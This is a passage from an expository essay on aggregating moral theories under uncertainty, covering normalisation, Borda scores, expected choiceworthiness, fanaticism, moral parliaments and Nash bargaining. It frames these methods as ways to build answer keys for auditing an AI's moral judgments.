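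The second argument uses small changes in credence. Suppose we know nothing about how credence is spread across theories, and then raise the credence in one of them slightly. The verdicts should improve by that theory's measure. Equal say means that the expected improvement is the same whichever theory we pick, which is true only if the theories have equal variance.

However, variance depends on how one counts options. In another of their examples, two theories score four options 18, 16, 6, 0 and 10, 4, 4, 22, and both sets of scores have a variance of 54. Listing the last option as two options raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2. Equalizing them now requires shrinking the second theory's scores relative to the first's, although nothing morally important has changed. MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving each option a size, which is shared among its parts if the option is split. The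 Stanford Encyclopedia expresses doubt that there is a principled way to choose the sizes.

Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, proposes giving every theory the same number of points, say 100, to divide among the options in proportion to the scores it assigns them, which cannot be negative. Leicht argues that this combines equal say with sensitivity to stakes. In one example, the options are a trillion people at a well-being of 100 and a hundred people at 101. The total view gives almost all its points to the larger population. The average view gives about 50 points to each, so it has little effect on the result.

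This sensitivity depends on where the zero is. In a choice between killing one person and letting five die, an absolute ban on killing gives killing 0 points and refraining 100. If the auditor scores utilitarianism by counting survivors among the six people involved, killing scores 5 and refraining scores 1, which become 83 and 17 points. Killing then wins if credence in utilitarianism is above 60%. If the auditor instead counts survivors among all 1,000 residents of the town, the scores are 999 and 995, which become 50.1 and 49.9 points. Killing then wins only if that credence is above 99.8%, even though the difference is still four lives. Leicht assumes that most theories with numerical scores supply some information about the zero, but a utilitarian could defend either count.

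### How a bad option changes the right answer

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who has credence in two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. He receives four applications: cash transfers to poor communities, leaflets promoting veganism, a project to eradicate a disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals, and migraine research that would inject rats with an enormous number of randomly chosen chemicals.

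The table shows the scores on each theory and the combined result if Abdullah's credence is evenly split and he equalises the range.

| Application | All-species score | Humans-only score | Combined, first three applications | Combined, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.929 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.914 |
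| Rat research | −50 | 0 | – | 0.000 |

With three applications, disease eradication wins. Adding the rat research makes cash transfers the winner, although both theories rank the rat research below both of those projects. The rat research widens the range of scores on the all-species theory from 10 to 70, so disease eradication's 5-point lead over cash transfers shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.07 after normalising. Cash transfers' lead on the humans-only theory stays at 0.1, which is now the larger of the two.

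Equalising the variance changes the winner in the same way. With Leicht's fixed sum, the winner also changes, but because the zero moves. Disease eradication wins among the first three applications with the original scores. The method doesn't allow negative scores, so listing the rat research means raising every all-species score, say by 50. The first three become 60, 70 and 65, which earn nearly equal shares of the points, and cash transfers win. Cash transfers would win with the raised scores even if the rat research were not on the list.

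In an audit, an AI that recommended disease eradication would be marked right on the three-option question and wrong on the four-option one. Test writers often add an obviously bad option to see whether anyone picks it. If the answer key comes from a normalised mixture, adding that option can change the correct answer even if nobody picks it.

To fix this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest normalising using only options that no other option beats or equals on every theory. This removes the rat research from the calculation and makes disease eradication the winner again. But suppose the fourth application is instead a drastic scheme that helps animals at great cost to people, scoring 21 on the all-species theory and −100 on the humans-only one. This scheme stays in the calculation because the all-species theory ranks it first. It stretches the humans-only range from 10 to 110, and the vegan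 leaflets now win with 0.91 to disease eradication's 0.72.

Abdullah doesn't really need to normalise. Cash transfers score 10 on both theories, which makes sense if both count benefits to humans equally and the transfers don't affect animals. On the raw scores, disease eradication wins with an average of 12, against 10 for cash transfers, and neither extra application changes that. When theories share a value, an auditor has good reason to use it before turning to normalisation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also explore modelling the choice as a bargain between theories, which avoids comparing units.

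### Theories that only rank options

These methods all rescale scores, but many theories don't provide any, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out. Kantian ethics sorts acts into those that satisfy the Categorical Imperative, Kant's basic principle of morality, and those that violate it. It doesn't rate murder as, for example, ten times as wrong as lying. Commonsense morality ranks some wrongs as worse than others, but rarely specifies how much worse. A theory that ranks options without measuring the gaps between them is ordinal, and one that also measures the gaps is cardinal.

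For ordinal theories, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule, a method from voting theory. In its simplest form, an option gets one point from each theory for every option that theory ranks below it. The auditor multiplies each theory's points by the credence in that theory and adds up the results for each option. Suppose three theories rank options A, B and C as in the second column of this table.

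| Credence | Ranking of three options | Ranking with two near-copies of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | A, B, C | A, A′, A″, B, C |
| 0.35 | C, B, A | C, B, A, A′, A″ |
| 0.25 | B, C, A | B, C, A, A′, A″ |

Option A gets 0.40 × 2 = 0.80, B gets 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25, and C gets 0.95. B wins because every theory ranks it first or second. Picking the option most likely to be best would give A, even though two of the three theories rank it last.

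B also beats each of the others head to head, and some voting methods always choose such an option when there is one. MacAskill and colleagues reject these methods because raising the credence in a theory can lead to a result that is worse according to that theory, which never happens under the Borda rule.

It is vulnerable to copies, however. Suppose the test's author adds two variations on A that every theory ranks just below it, as in the last column. A now gets 0.40 × 4 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.80 and B gets 2.45, so A wins even though the auditor is still 60% sure that B is better.

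Giving each option a size, as with variance, solves the problem here. A, B and C each start with a size of one third, and A shares its third equally with its copies. An option's score is now the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. B wins again, by 0.17 to 0.09. But the auditor has to recognise the copies. A utilitarian may see almost no difference between refusing a request, refusing it politely and refusing it with an explanation, while a virtue ethicist may see important differences.

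The Borda rule also throws away information when theories do measure how much better one option is than another. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with two equally likely theories. One scores options A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the other scores them at 0, 90 and 100. B is nearly the best option on both theories, but the Borda rule ranks all three equally.

Real mixtures are likely to contain both ordinal and cardinal theories. MacAskill and colleagues very tentatively suggest treating Borda scores as if they measured choiceworthiness, and equalising their variance with that of the cardinal theories. Leicht similarly places an ordinal theory's options at equal intervals. Critics object that this adds information the theory does not contain. Leicht replies that an ordinal theory provides no reason to prefer any other spacing, so equal intervals are the least arbitrary choice.

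Equal intervals are better than unequal ones for that reason, but they can still misrepresent a theory badly. Suppose commonsense morality ranks telling the truth above lying, and lying above killing. Equal intervals place lying halfway between telling the truth and killing, which hardly anyone believes. Theories on which some options can't be compared are even harder to put on a common scale, because they don't provide a complete ranking. MacAskill and colleagues set such theories aside when they develop the Borda rule and equal variance.

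### Which options to normalise over

Both the Borda rule and the normalisation methods need a set of options. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to use only the options available in the choice at hand, because nobody can rank an option among all conceivable options. Under this approach, removing a losing option can change the winner, even for ordinal theories. In one of their examples, a manager has three job candidates. His credences are 0.3 in a theory that ranks them A, B, C, 0.3 in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 0.4 in one that ranks them C, A, B. Under the Borda rule, C wins. If A withdraws, B wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

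An audit can take a middle course by normalising once over the whole test set. This keeps the exchange rate between any two theories fixed throughout the test and lets some cases have higher stakes than others.

Suppose a test has two cases. In the first, breaking a trivial promise would save a life. Utilitarianism favours breaking it by 100 units, and deontology favours keeping it by 1. In the second, a lie would spare a friend some embarrassment. Utilitarianism favours lying by 1 unit, and deontology favours honesty by 5. An auditor who gives the two theories equal credence and normalises each case separately gets a tie in both. If the auditor instead rescales each theory so that its largest gap in the whole test is 1, both results seem sensible, with breaking the promise winning the first case by 1 to 0.2 and honesty winning the second by 1 to 0.01.

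But now the answers depend on which cases are in the test. Suppose the author adds a third case, about a policy that would save 1,000 lives, where the deontological gap is at most 5. The largest utilitarian gap is now 100,000, so the utilitarian gap in the promise case shrinks from 1 to 0.001. Deontology's 0.2 outweighs it, and the answer counted as correct is to keep the trivial promise and let someone die. An author who fills a test with catastrophes therefore reduces utilitarianism's influence in all the everyday cases. Equalising the variance reduces this effect in a long test, because it averages over many cases, but a single extreme case can still dominate an average of squares.

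Using a larger set of options doesn't make the choice of set neutral. MacAskill and colleagues show this with total and average utilitarianism. If we make the two theories agree about the stakes in a world with only one person, the total view decides almost every real question about population. If we make them agree in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view does. Even normalising over all possible options would require deciding how much weight to give each kind of option.

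An auditor could choose cases that reflect what people ask the AI, but what they ask doesn't show how bad a broken promise is compared with a death. The auditor can at least settle on the cases and the options before collecting any of the AI's answers, so nobody can choose them to suit the result.

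## Expected choiceworthiness as the answer key

Once an auditor has the theories on a common scale, the multiply-and-add method gives each option a number, its expected choiceworthiness. The option with the highest number is the correct answer to the case. For an option A and theories T₁, T₂ and so on,

EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + …

where C(T₁) is the credence in the first theory and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that theory. MacAskill and colleagues defend this rule for theories that measure the gaps between options in comparable units. Two simpler rules, My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, need no common scale, and they can give a different answer key from the same credences.

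### Three rules, three dinners

In Newberry and Ord's example of Kira's dinner, the three rules lead to different choices. Newberry and Ord specify her credences and which dishes each view permits, but they give no scores. The scores in this table are invented, on the assumption that the four views share a scale.

| View | Credence | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
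| Only human welfare counts | 0.40 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Pigs count too, but not clams | 0.30 | −20 | 2 | 1 |
| All animals count | 0.10 | −20 | −10 | 1 |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 0.20 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected choiceworthiness** | | **−16.8** | **0.4** | **0.8** |

My Favourite Theory picks the pie, because the view with the most credence favours it. My Favourite Option picks the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible, against 40% for the pie and 30% for the curry. Expected choiceworthiness picks the curry, by 0.8 to 0.4. An AI that recommends any of these dishes to Kira is therefore right under one rule and wrong under the other two.

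The curry's lead is fragile, however. If eating the clams scores −5 instead of −10 on the view that all animals count, the linguine wins by 0.9 to 0.8. The two dishes tie at −6. The correct answer therefore depends on one number, in a theory Kira thinks is 90% likely to be false, and it is hard to see how anyone would determine whether it is −5 or −10.

The case against the pie is much more secure, because the pie would score −6.8 even if the ban on pork were ignored. An auditor could confidently mark down an AI for recommending the pie, but not for choosing the linguine over the curry.

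### Following the most probable theory

My Favourite Theory would spare an auditor from finding exchange rates. It also resembles what many people already do. Gustafsson (2022) observes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to follow that theory. But under this rule the mixture standard becomes a single-theory key. The credences only choose the theory, and they can't do that if the auditor weights the theories equally.

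As the wallet case showed, the rule's verdict also depends on how finely one divides the theories. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of someone who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism. Under My Favourite Theory, this person should follow utilitarianism even when it conflicts with all 98 versions.

Gustafsson replies that this objection needs one of two assumptions. The first is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, but this is My Favourite Option, which has its own problems. The second is that the 98 versions belong together. In that case there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. This reply is fair, though someone still has to find that way of grouping them.

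My Favourite Option avoids that problem but, like My Favourite Theory, ignores how much is at stake. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, someone has 51% credence that the difference between acts and omissions doesn't matter morally and 49% credence that it matters a great deal. This person can seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. Refusing is slightly wrong on the first view, and going ahead is gravely wrong on the second. Both rules recommend going ahead because of the two-point difference in credence, so an auditor using either would count an AI's refusal as an error, and perhaps as evidence of omission bias.

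The simpler rules also exclude compromises. In another case from MacAskill and colleagues, Susan is evenly split on whether chimpanzee welfare matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. Both rules permit either of the first two options and exclude the third, which looks like the only responsible choice.

Defenders of the simpler rules can object that using "slightly" and "gravely" means comparing stakes across theories, which they think is impossible. Gustafsson takes that objection seriously, and his argument against My Favourite Theory avoids such comparisons.

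Suppose you are evenly split between two theories. You know that a new argument is about to raise your credence in one of them to 0.6, but you don't know which one. If it supports the first theory, you will choose between a bold option, which scores 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, and a safe option, which scores 4 on both. If it supports the second theory, you will face the same choice with the two theories' scores swapped.

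My Favourite Theory recommends the bold option either way. But if the first theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument will support that theory, so always choosing the bold option has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always playing safe scores 4. The same is true if the second theory is true, so the bold plan is worse under both theories. Gustafsson concludes that we should reject My Favourite Theory, which he and Olle Torpman had defended in 2014.

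My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and the methods that equalise range or variance within each choice all recommend the bold option too. If the two theories share a scale, expected choiceworthiness recommends the safe one, by 4 to 3.4. Gustafsson argues that a rule can avoid the problem only if it compares theories or lets options that are no longer available affect the choice. This is a strong reason to want a common scale, but it doesn't show that one exists.

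The argument has less force against an answer key with fixed credences. My Favourite Theory would then follow the same theory throughout the test, so its answers would all be acceptable by that theory's standards. The problem returns if the credences vary from case to case, as they do for the robot in *Accounting for Context*.

Even with fixed credences, My Favourite Option's pairwise verdicts can be circular, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Suppose three equally likely theories rank three options, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three theories prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If a test presents each pair separately, an AI with a consistent ranking must get at least one answer wrong. Expected choiceworthiness on a fixed scale can't produce such a circle, because each option has the same number in every comparison.

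### The analogy with uncertainty about facts

The main positive argument for the formula is that we already use a similar one for uncertainty about facts. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia applies it to Jill, the physician with three drugs. If a complete cure is worth 100, a partial cure 90 and the patient's death −100, each of the two mystery drugs has an expected utility of 0 and the safe drug has 90. Replacing the possible outcomes with moral theories, and their probabilities with credences, gives expected choiceworthiness.

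MacAskill and colleagues defend assigning probabilities to moral theories against the objection that a basic moral principle, unlike the result of a coin toss, is presumably either true or false in all circumstances. They give the example of a bet that pays $1 if the 1,000th decimal digit of π is a 7. That digit couldn't have been different either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should treat the chance as one in ten and pay up to 10 cents for the bet.

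They also imagine a woman deciding whether to eat chicken. She is sure it would be wrong to eat a person, but unsure whether chickens count as persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, which is a question of fact, or about which experiences make something a person, which is a moral question. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, she might need to find out which kind she had before deciding. MacAskill and colleagues find that bizarre, and it does seem odd.

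The bet on π pays in dollars whatever the digit is, but two moral theories may have no common unit. Until the auditor supplies one, the analogy with the bet gives no reason to add the theories' scores together.

The analogy also leaves open how much risk to accept. Some philosophers think that a rational person may give extra weight to the worst outcomes. MacAskill and colleagues are open to this, and say that whatever attitude to risk is correct under uncertainty about facts should also apply under uncertainty about moral theories. A cautious auditor could therefore accept the analogy and still choose a formula other than expected choiceworthiness. Critics also charge that expected choiceworthiness is consequentialist in spirit. If they are right, a mixture scored this way may be less neutral than it looks.

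### Better, required and merely permitted

In tests of moral judgment, the question is often whether an act is wrong. Expected choiceworthiness only ranks the options, and deriving a verdict of "wrong" from a ranking can be harder than it looks.

Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. Hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to give. So it might seem that anyone with the slightest credence in Singer's conclusion should give, since giving is certainly permissible and keeping the money might not be. Critics conclude that the formula demands too much.

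MacAskill and colleagues reply that if Singer is wrong, giving the money away may be slightly worse than keeping it, because there may be some reason to spend it on oneself or one's family. Whether to give therefore depends on one's credence in Singer's view and on the stakes. They estimate that $3,200 given to an effective charity saves about one child's life, and they think it would be wrong to refuse to spend that much even to spare a drowning child a one-in-ten chance of death. This suggests that giving matters at least ten times as much if Singer is right as keeping the money does if he is wrong, so a credence of 10% in his view is enough to make giving the better option. They are much less sure that refusing would be wrong if the chance of death were one in a hundred. If the ratio of the stakes is under 100, a credence below 1% may not be enough.

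The calculation is rough, as they admit, and leaves the answer unsettled for many credences between 1% and 10%. But it shows that the formula doesn't automatically favor the most demanding theory.

Suppose an AI tells a user, "You may keep the money, but giving it away would be better." The claim that giving is better can match the ranking, but "you may keep the money" treats giving as supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. On a popular account, whether an act is supererogatory depends partly on whether people deserve praise for doing it, not only on the strength of the reasons for it. MacAskill and colleagues accept that their formula does not cover praise and blame. An auditor who scores the words "you may" therefore needs a further rule, such as treating any option within a certain distance of the best as permissible, so it would be simpler to ask the AI which option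 is better.

### A theory held at 1%

The formula accounts for stakes but can give them too much weight. Suppose an auditor gives 1% credence to a theory that Newberry and Ord use as an example, on which killing any animal, even the smallest insect and even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. The other theories give insects no moral weight, and all the theories value human lives equally. An ambulance driver can save a patient, but the drive will kill 200 insects. The expected loss is 0.01 × 200 = 2 human lives, and the expected benefit is one life. Under this key, an AI that tells the driver to go is wrong, even though the auditor is 99% sure that the insects don't matter.

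Fanaticism occurs when a theory with tiny credence and enormous stakes controls the combined verdict. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, by Szabo and colleagues, gives an example with a firefighting robot. One person has collapsed behind an open door on the right, and there is a 50% chance that four residents are trapped behind a closed door on the left. The robot has time for only one room. Utilitarianism favours the left room, where the expected number of people saved is two. A deontological theory favours the right, because it imposes a duty to save someone in plain and immediate danger.

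The robot has 0.99 credence in utilitarianism, which scores the left room at −1 and the right at −2. It has 0.01 credence in deontology, which scores them at −10,000 and −1,000. The expected totals are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right. It would still go right at any credence in deontology above about one in 9,000.

Szabo and colleagues, however, describe the deontological scores as a numerical proxy for the force of the obligation, not a measurement of it. If they had scored the rooms at −100 and −10 instead, the robot would have gone left, with an expected choiceworthiness of −1.99 against −2.08 for the alternative. An auditor should check where the large numbers came from before blaming the formula for a fanatical verdict. Normalisation would shrink these numbers, but it would also lose real differences in stakes.

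A theory can cause problems without assigning large numbers if it holds that most options can't be compared. It then gives the formula no choiceworthiness values to use. Newberry and Ord note that, on one reading, even a tiny credence in such a theory means that no two options can be compared.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an argument that small probabilities of enormous stakes should sometimes decide a choice. Suppose one option is certain to benefit one person, chosen at random from a million, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of benefiting all of them, each by slightly more. Each person has the same chance of benefiting under either option, but the benefit is slightly larger under the second. The second therefore seems better for each of them, even though choosing it means giving up a certain good for a tiny chance of a huge one.

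The more practical worry for an auditor is that if the insect theory decides most of the cases in a test, a low score mainly shows that the AI disagrees with a theory the auditor thinks is almost certainly false.

### Rules that resist fanaticism

Szabo and colleagues define fanaticism precisely, as a property of aggregation rules. A rule is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options you start with, you can add new theories with a total credence of at most k that determine the whole ranking of the options, overriding the original theories. They call a rule Pascalian, after Pascal's wager, if it is k-fanatical for every k above zero. They then prove results about four rules, all of which assume a common scale. The last column applies each rule to Kira's dinner, using the original scores.

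| Rule | How it picks an option | Credence a new theory may need to take over | Kira's dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Highest weighted average | Any, however small | Curry |
| Maximin | Highest worst score on any theory | Any, however small | Curry |
| Trimmed mean, 10% | Highest average after dropping up to 10% of the credence from each end | Just over 10% | Linguine |
| Highest median | Highest middle score, weighted by credence | No credence below 50% is enough | Linguine |

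Under both the trimmed mean and the highest median, the robot goes to the left room. These methods work like the scoring in some sports, where the judges' highest and lowest marks don't count. In Kira's case, trimming 10% removes the −10 for the clams, the score that decided the answer before. With the highest median, the linguine gets 2 and the curry gets 1, and those medians would be the same whether the clams scored −5 or −10 million.

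That is also a drawback, because if clams did suffer terribly, an auditor would want the key to reflect it. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that when one theory has more than half the credence, the highest median depends on that theory alone, whatever the stakes. In such cases it amounts to My Favourite Theory. It can even get easy cases wrong. If a theory with 60% credence rates two options equally and every other theory rates the first higher, the highest median gives a tie.

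Trimming brings back the problem of how finely to divide theories. Suppose a theory with 12% credence gives an option its lowest score. Trimming 10% leaves the theory in place, because removing it would cut more than 10%. If the auditor splits it into two nearly identical versions with 6% each, one of them drops out of the calculation for that option. Szabo and colleagues suspect that moderate trimming is the best compromise but leave the right amount to future work.

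Other remedies have similar problems. An auditor could ignore all theories below some threshold of credence, but any threshold seems arbitrary, and splitting a theory into versions could push each version below it. An auditor could also cap how much can be at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that if saving lives has a maximum total value, then for some number of lives, saving that many with probability p is better than saving any number, however large, with probability 0.99p. None of these rules is clearly better than the plain formula in every case, so the auditor has to choose which kind of mistake to risk.

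### Programs that apply the formula

In 2017 Kyle Bogosian proposed building machines that are uncertain about morality, and described how they could compute a combined verdict. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* sets out his reasons. Moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to work together, and with so many competing theories, a machine built on just one is unlikely to have the right one.

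His procedure has four steps:

1. Merge the theories whose scores are already comparable into one theory, using a credence-weighted average.
2. Give each ordinal theory's options Borda scores.
3. Divide every theory's scores by their standard deviation.
4. Multiply by the credences and add.

In *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021), Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus used a statistical model that represents moral differences within a society as a small number of classes of people, each with its own moral preferences. These classes take the place of the philosophical theories in Bogosian's framework.

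Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki implemented Bogosian's steps in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, presented at a 2023 workshop in Macao. They trained three copies of DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, one each on the utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical parts of the ETHICS dataset, and weighted the three equally. The training data only approximated the theories. Crowdworkers without special training in ethics wrote it, and the utilitarian part rated the well-being of the person described in a sentence rather than of everyone affected, which is closer to self-interest than to utilitarianism.

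The researchers then tested the models on short commonsense judgments from the same dataset.

| Model | Agreement with commonsense answers |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 76.5% |
| Deontological | 71.5% |
| Virtue-ethical | 77.1% |
| Combined | 82.3% |

Combining imperfect classifiers tends to improve accuracy in any subject, so the combined model's lead could arise without any special insight from combining moral theories. If three models with these accuracies made independent errors, a simple majority vote would be right about 84% of the time.

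In the second experiment, three PhD students in philosophy judged pairs of sentences. The combined model matched their moral judgments in 14 of 16 pairs, and Delphi, the existing system, matched them in 13, a difference too small to mean anything. The procedure may also have been simpler than the formula suggests. A representative set of actions is hard to choose, so the researchers computed standard deviations over the options at hand. With two options, this reduces the method to a majority vote among three equally weighted models.

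The students' comments are more informative. Two of the three preferred a direct answer about a single act to a ranking of options. All three thought neither system would help an expert, and two thought neither would help a non-expert, because the systems gave no reasons.

In the same work, Takeshita and his colleagues warn that a classifier's probability is not a choiceworthiness. It reflects how confident the classifier is that an act is wrong, not how serious the wrong is. They therefore recommend using only the order of such outputs when a theory is ordinal. But even the order can be misleading. A classifier might be 99% sure that stealing a pen is wrong and only 70% sure that a mercy killing is wrong, because its training data contain conflicting judgments about mercy killing. Ranking the acts by these probabilities would make the theft worse than the killing. It would be safer to ask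 each theory's model which of two acts is worse.

Later work, including that of Szabo and colleagues and *Accounting for Context*, has changed the rule and the credences more than the evidence about particular theories. Current language models can give reasons along with a theory's verdict, which would answer the students' main complaint if the models stay within the theory. The gap in testing is harder to fill. The commonsense items in ETHICS avoid controversial topics, so they can't show whether a combined verdict is good where the theories conflict, and common sense is too divided in those cases to serve as the standard.

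## A moral parliament as the answer key

Expected choiceworthiness needs an exchange rate between theories, and it can let a theory with 1% credence decide a case if the stakes on that theory are large enough. A moral parliament is meant to avoid both problems. Imaginary delegates represent the theories, bargain and vote, and the option they choose goes into the answer key. Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2009 and developed it with Toby Ord, and Newberry and Ord later worked out a specific version.

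### Delegates, bargaining and a lottery

Their parliament reaches a decision in four steps:

1. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, so a theory with 30% credence holds 30 of 100 seats.
2. The delegates bargain. They can propose new options, agree to back a compromise, or trade votes on one question for votes on another.
3. Each delegate votes for one option.
4. A lottery picks the winner, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

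Newberry and Ord call the last two steps proportional chances voting. Under majority voting, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49. The lottery gives the majority good reason to bargain for those 49 votes, because they carry a 49% chance of an outcome the majority may detest.

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) show how this can work with a case in which a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking a shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves some of each. The person deciding is evenly split between Peter Singer's utilitarianism, which in this example values a canary's life as highly as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's view, which values it a quarter as much. The scores below are theirs, and the last two columns add the expected choiceworthiness under two possible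 exchange rates.

| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view | Expected, if a giraffe counts the same on both views | Expected, if a canary counts the same on both views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 | 12.5 | 20 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 | 12 | 24 |

If the delegates fail to agree, they vote for their own favourites and the lottery becomes a coin toss between the two shafts. That toss is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 on Singer's view and 8 on Kagan's, so both groups gain by agreeing to it. Maximising expected choiceworthiness means saving the canaries under one exchange rate between the theories and the giraffes under the other. The parliament doesn't need an exchange rate, because each delegate judges the options by only one theory.

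The delegates need to compare gambles, such as a guaranteed 16 against a coin toss between 10 and 20. If their theory only ranks the options, they have no way to decide how much to concede.

A lottery will sometimes pick an option that almost every delegate opposed. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain and vote believing that a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. This method preserves the incentive to compromise and gives an auditor one correct answer instead of a set of probabilities. Newberry and Ord expect the method to choose the lentil curry for Kira's dinner, as expected choiceworthiness probably would.

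Bargaining helps only if the delegates can find a compromise. When the only options are to kill one person or let five die, and nothing else is negotiable, they have nothing to trade. If 51 delegates oppose killing and 49 favour it, refraining wins, and it would still win if five million lives were at stake. In such cases the parliament gives the same answer as My Favourite Option.

### What large stakes can buy

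Insensitivity to stakes also protects the parliament from fanaticism. In the case of the firefighting robot, 99 of 100 delegates are utilitarians who vote for the left room. The deontological delegate has one vote, whether the left room's score under deontology is −10,000 or −10 billion. Splitting a theory more finely doesn't matter either, because delegates for ten variants of utilitarianism will vote together whenever the variants agree.

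Stakes can still affect the result when several questions are open at once, because delegates can concede a question that matters little on their theory in return for support on one that matters a lot. But they can't gain influence overall by treating every question as vital.

Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament is better at finding compromises. Suppose one option scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, and another scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. A third option that scores 0.4 on both can never have the highest expected choiceworthiness, whatever the credences and the exchange rate. They think a tolerable compromise is intuitively more appropriate than either extreme in cases like this.

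However, proportional chances voting wouldn't select that option either if delegates judge a lottery by its expected score. With an even split, a lottery between the extremes is worth 0.5 to each side, so both would turn down a guaranteed 0.4. With an uneven split, the larger side would expect even more from the lottery. The parliament's advantage in such cases seems to be that it can identify a good compromise without an exchange rate.

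### The Nash bargaining formula

Newberry and Ord don't specify which deal the delegates would strike when several are possible. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do, by setting voting aside and using a standard formula from bargaining theory, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what happens if the bargaining fails. A theory's gain from an option is the option's score minus the score of the disagreement point. The formula raises each theory's gain to the power of its credence and multiplies the results:

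N(A) = (CW₁(A) − d₁)^p₁ × (CW₂(A) − d₂)^p₂ × …

Here p₁ is the credence in the first theory and d₁ is the disagreement point's score on that theory. The option with the highest N wins, provided it is no worse than the disagreement point on any theory.

Multiplying the gains makes each theory's units irrelevant. If we multiply all of one theory's scores by 1,000, every option's N grows by the same factor and the winner stays the same. Splitting a theory with credence 0.4 into two identical theories with credence 0.2 also changes nothing, because x^0.2 × x^0.2 = x^0.4.

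In one of their examples, option A scores (1, 0) on two theories, B scores (0.7, 0.7) and C scores (0, 1). The disagreement point is (0, 0), the worst available score on each theory. If the credence in the first theory is from 0.3 to 0.7, B beats A, C and every lottery among the three. With credence split evenly, for example, N is 0.7 for B and 0.5 for a coin toss between A and C. Expected choiceworthiness would favour B for the same range of credences if the two theories' scores were comparable as they stand.

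Outside that range the winner is a lottery. At a credence of 0.8 in the first theory, the lottery gives A a one-third chance and B a two-thirds chance. If an auditor excludes lotteries to get a single correct answer, B wins even at a credence of 0.99, because A gains nothing on the second theory and so its product is zero.

### Choosing the disagreement point

When people bargain, the disagreement point is what would actually happen if they failed to agree, such as a strike if wage talks fail. Moral theories don't literally bargain, so someone has to choose a disagreement point for them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the worst available score on each theory, a lottery that gives each theory's favourite option a chance equal to the credence in that theory, and doing nothing.

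The choice of disagreement point can change the answer key. In the example, if the disagreement point is the lottery between favourites, B wins outright only for credences between about 0.44 and 0.56. For other credences, the winner is again a lottery that includes B.

Irrelevant options can change the winner here too. In the case of Abdullah's grants, the disease eradication project wins among the first three applications if the disagreement point is the worst score on each theory. Adding the rat research lowers the worst all-species score from 10 to −50, and cash transfers then win narrowly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest the same remedy as for normalisation, which is to leave out any option that another option beats or equals on every theory, so neither method has an advantage here.

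The protection against fanaticism also depends on the disagreement point. Suppose one option scores 1,001 points above it on a theory with 99% credence and 1 point above it on a theory with 1% credence, while a second option scores 1,000 and 11. The second option wins, although the auditor is 99% sure that the first is better. The more probable theory's delegates are in a weak position because a failed negotiation would be a disaster on their theory. They give up only one point here, so the result may not be objectionable, but it shows that the formula can let a very improbable theory decide.

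Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also question what the formula counts as a compromise. James wants to give to charity but is unsure whether reducing poverty or helping animals does far more good. If the good done is proportional to the money spent, maximizing expected choiceworthiness usually sends everything to one cause. The bargaining formula, with the worst scores as the disagreement point, splits the money in proportion to his credences. Many donors find that attractive. But the formula gives the same score to a weighted coin toss that decides which cause gets the whole sum, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a coin.

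### One decision or two

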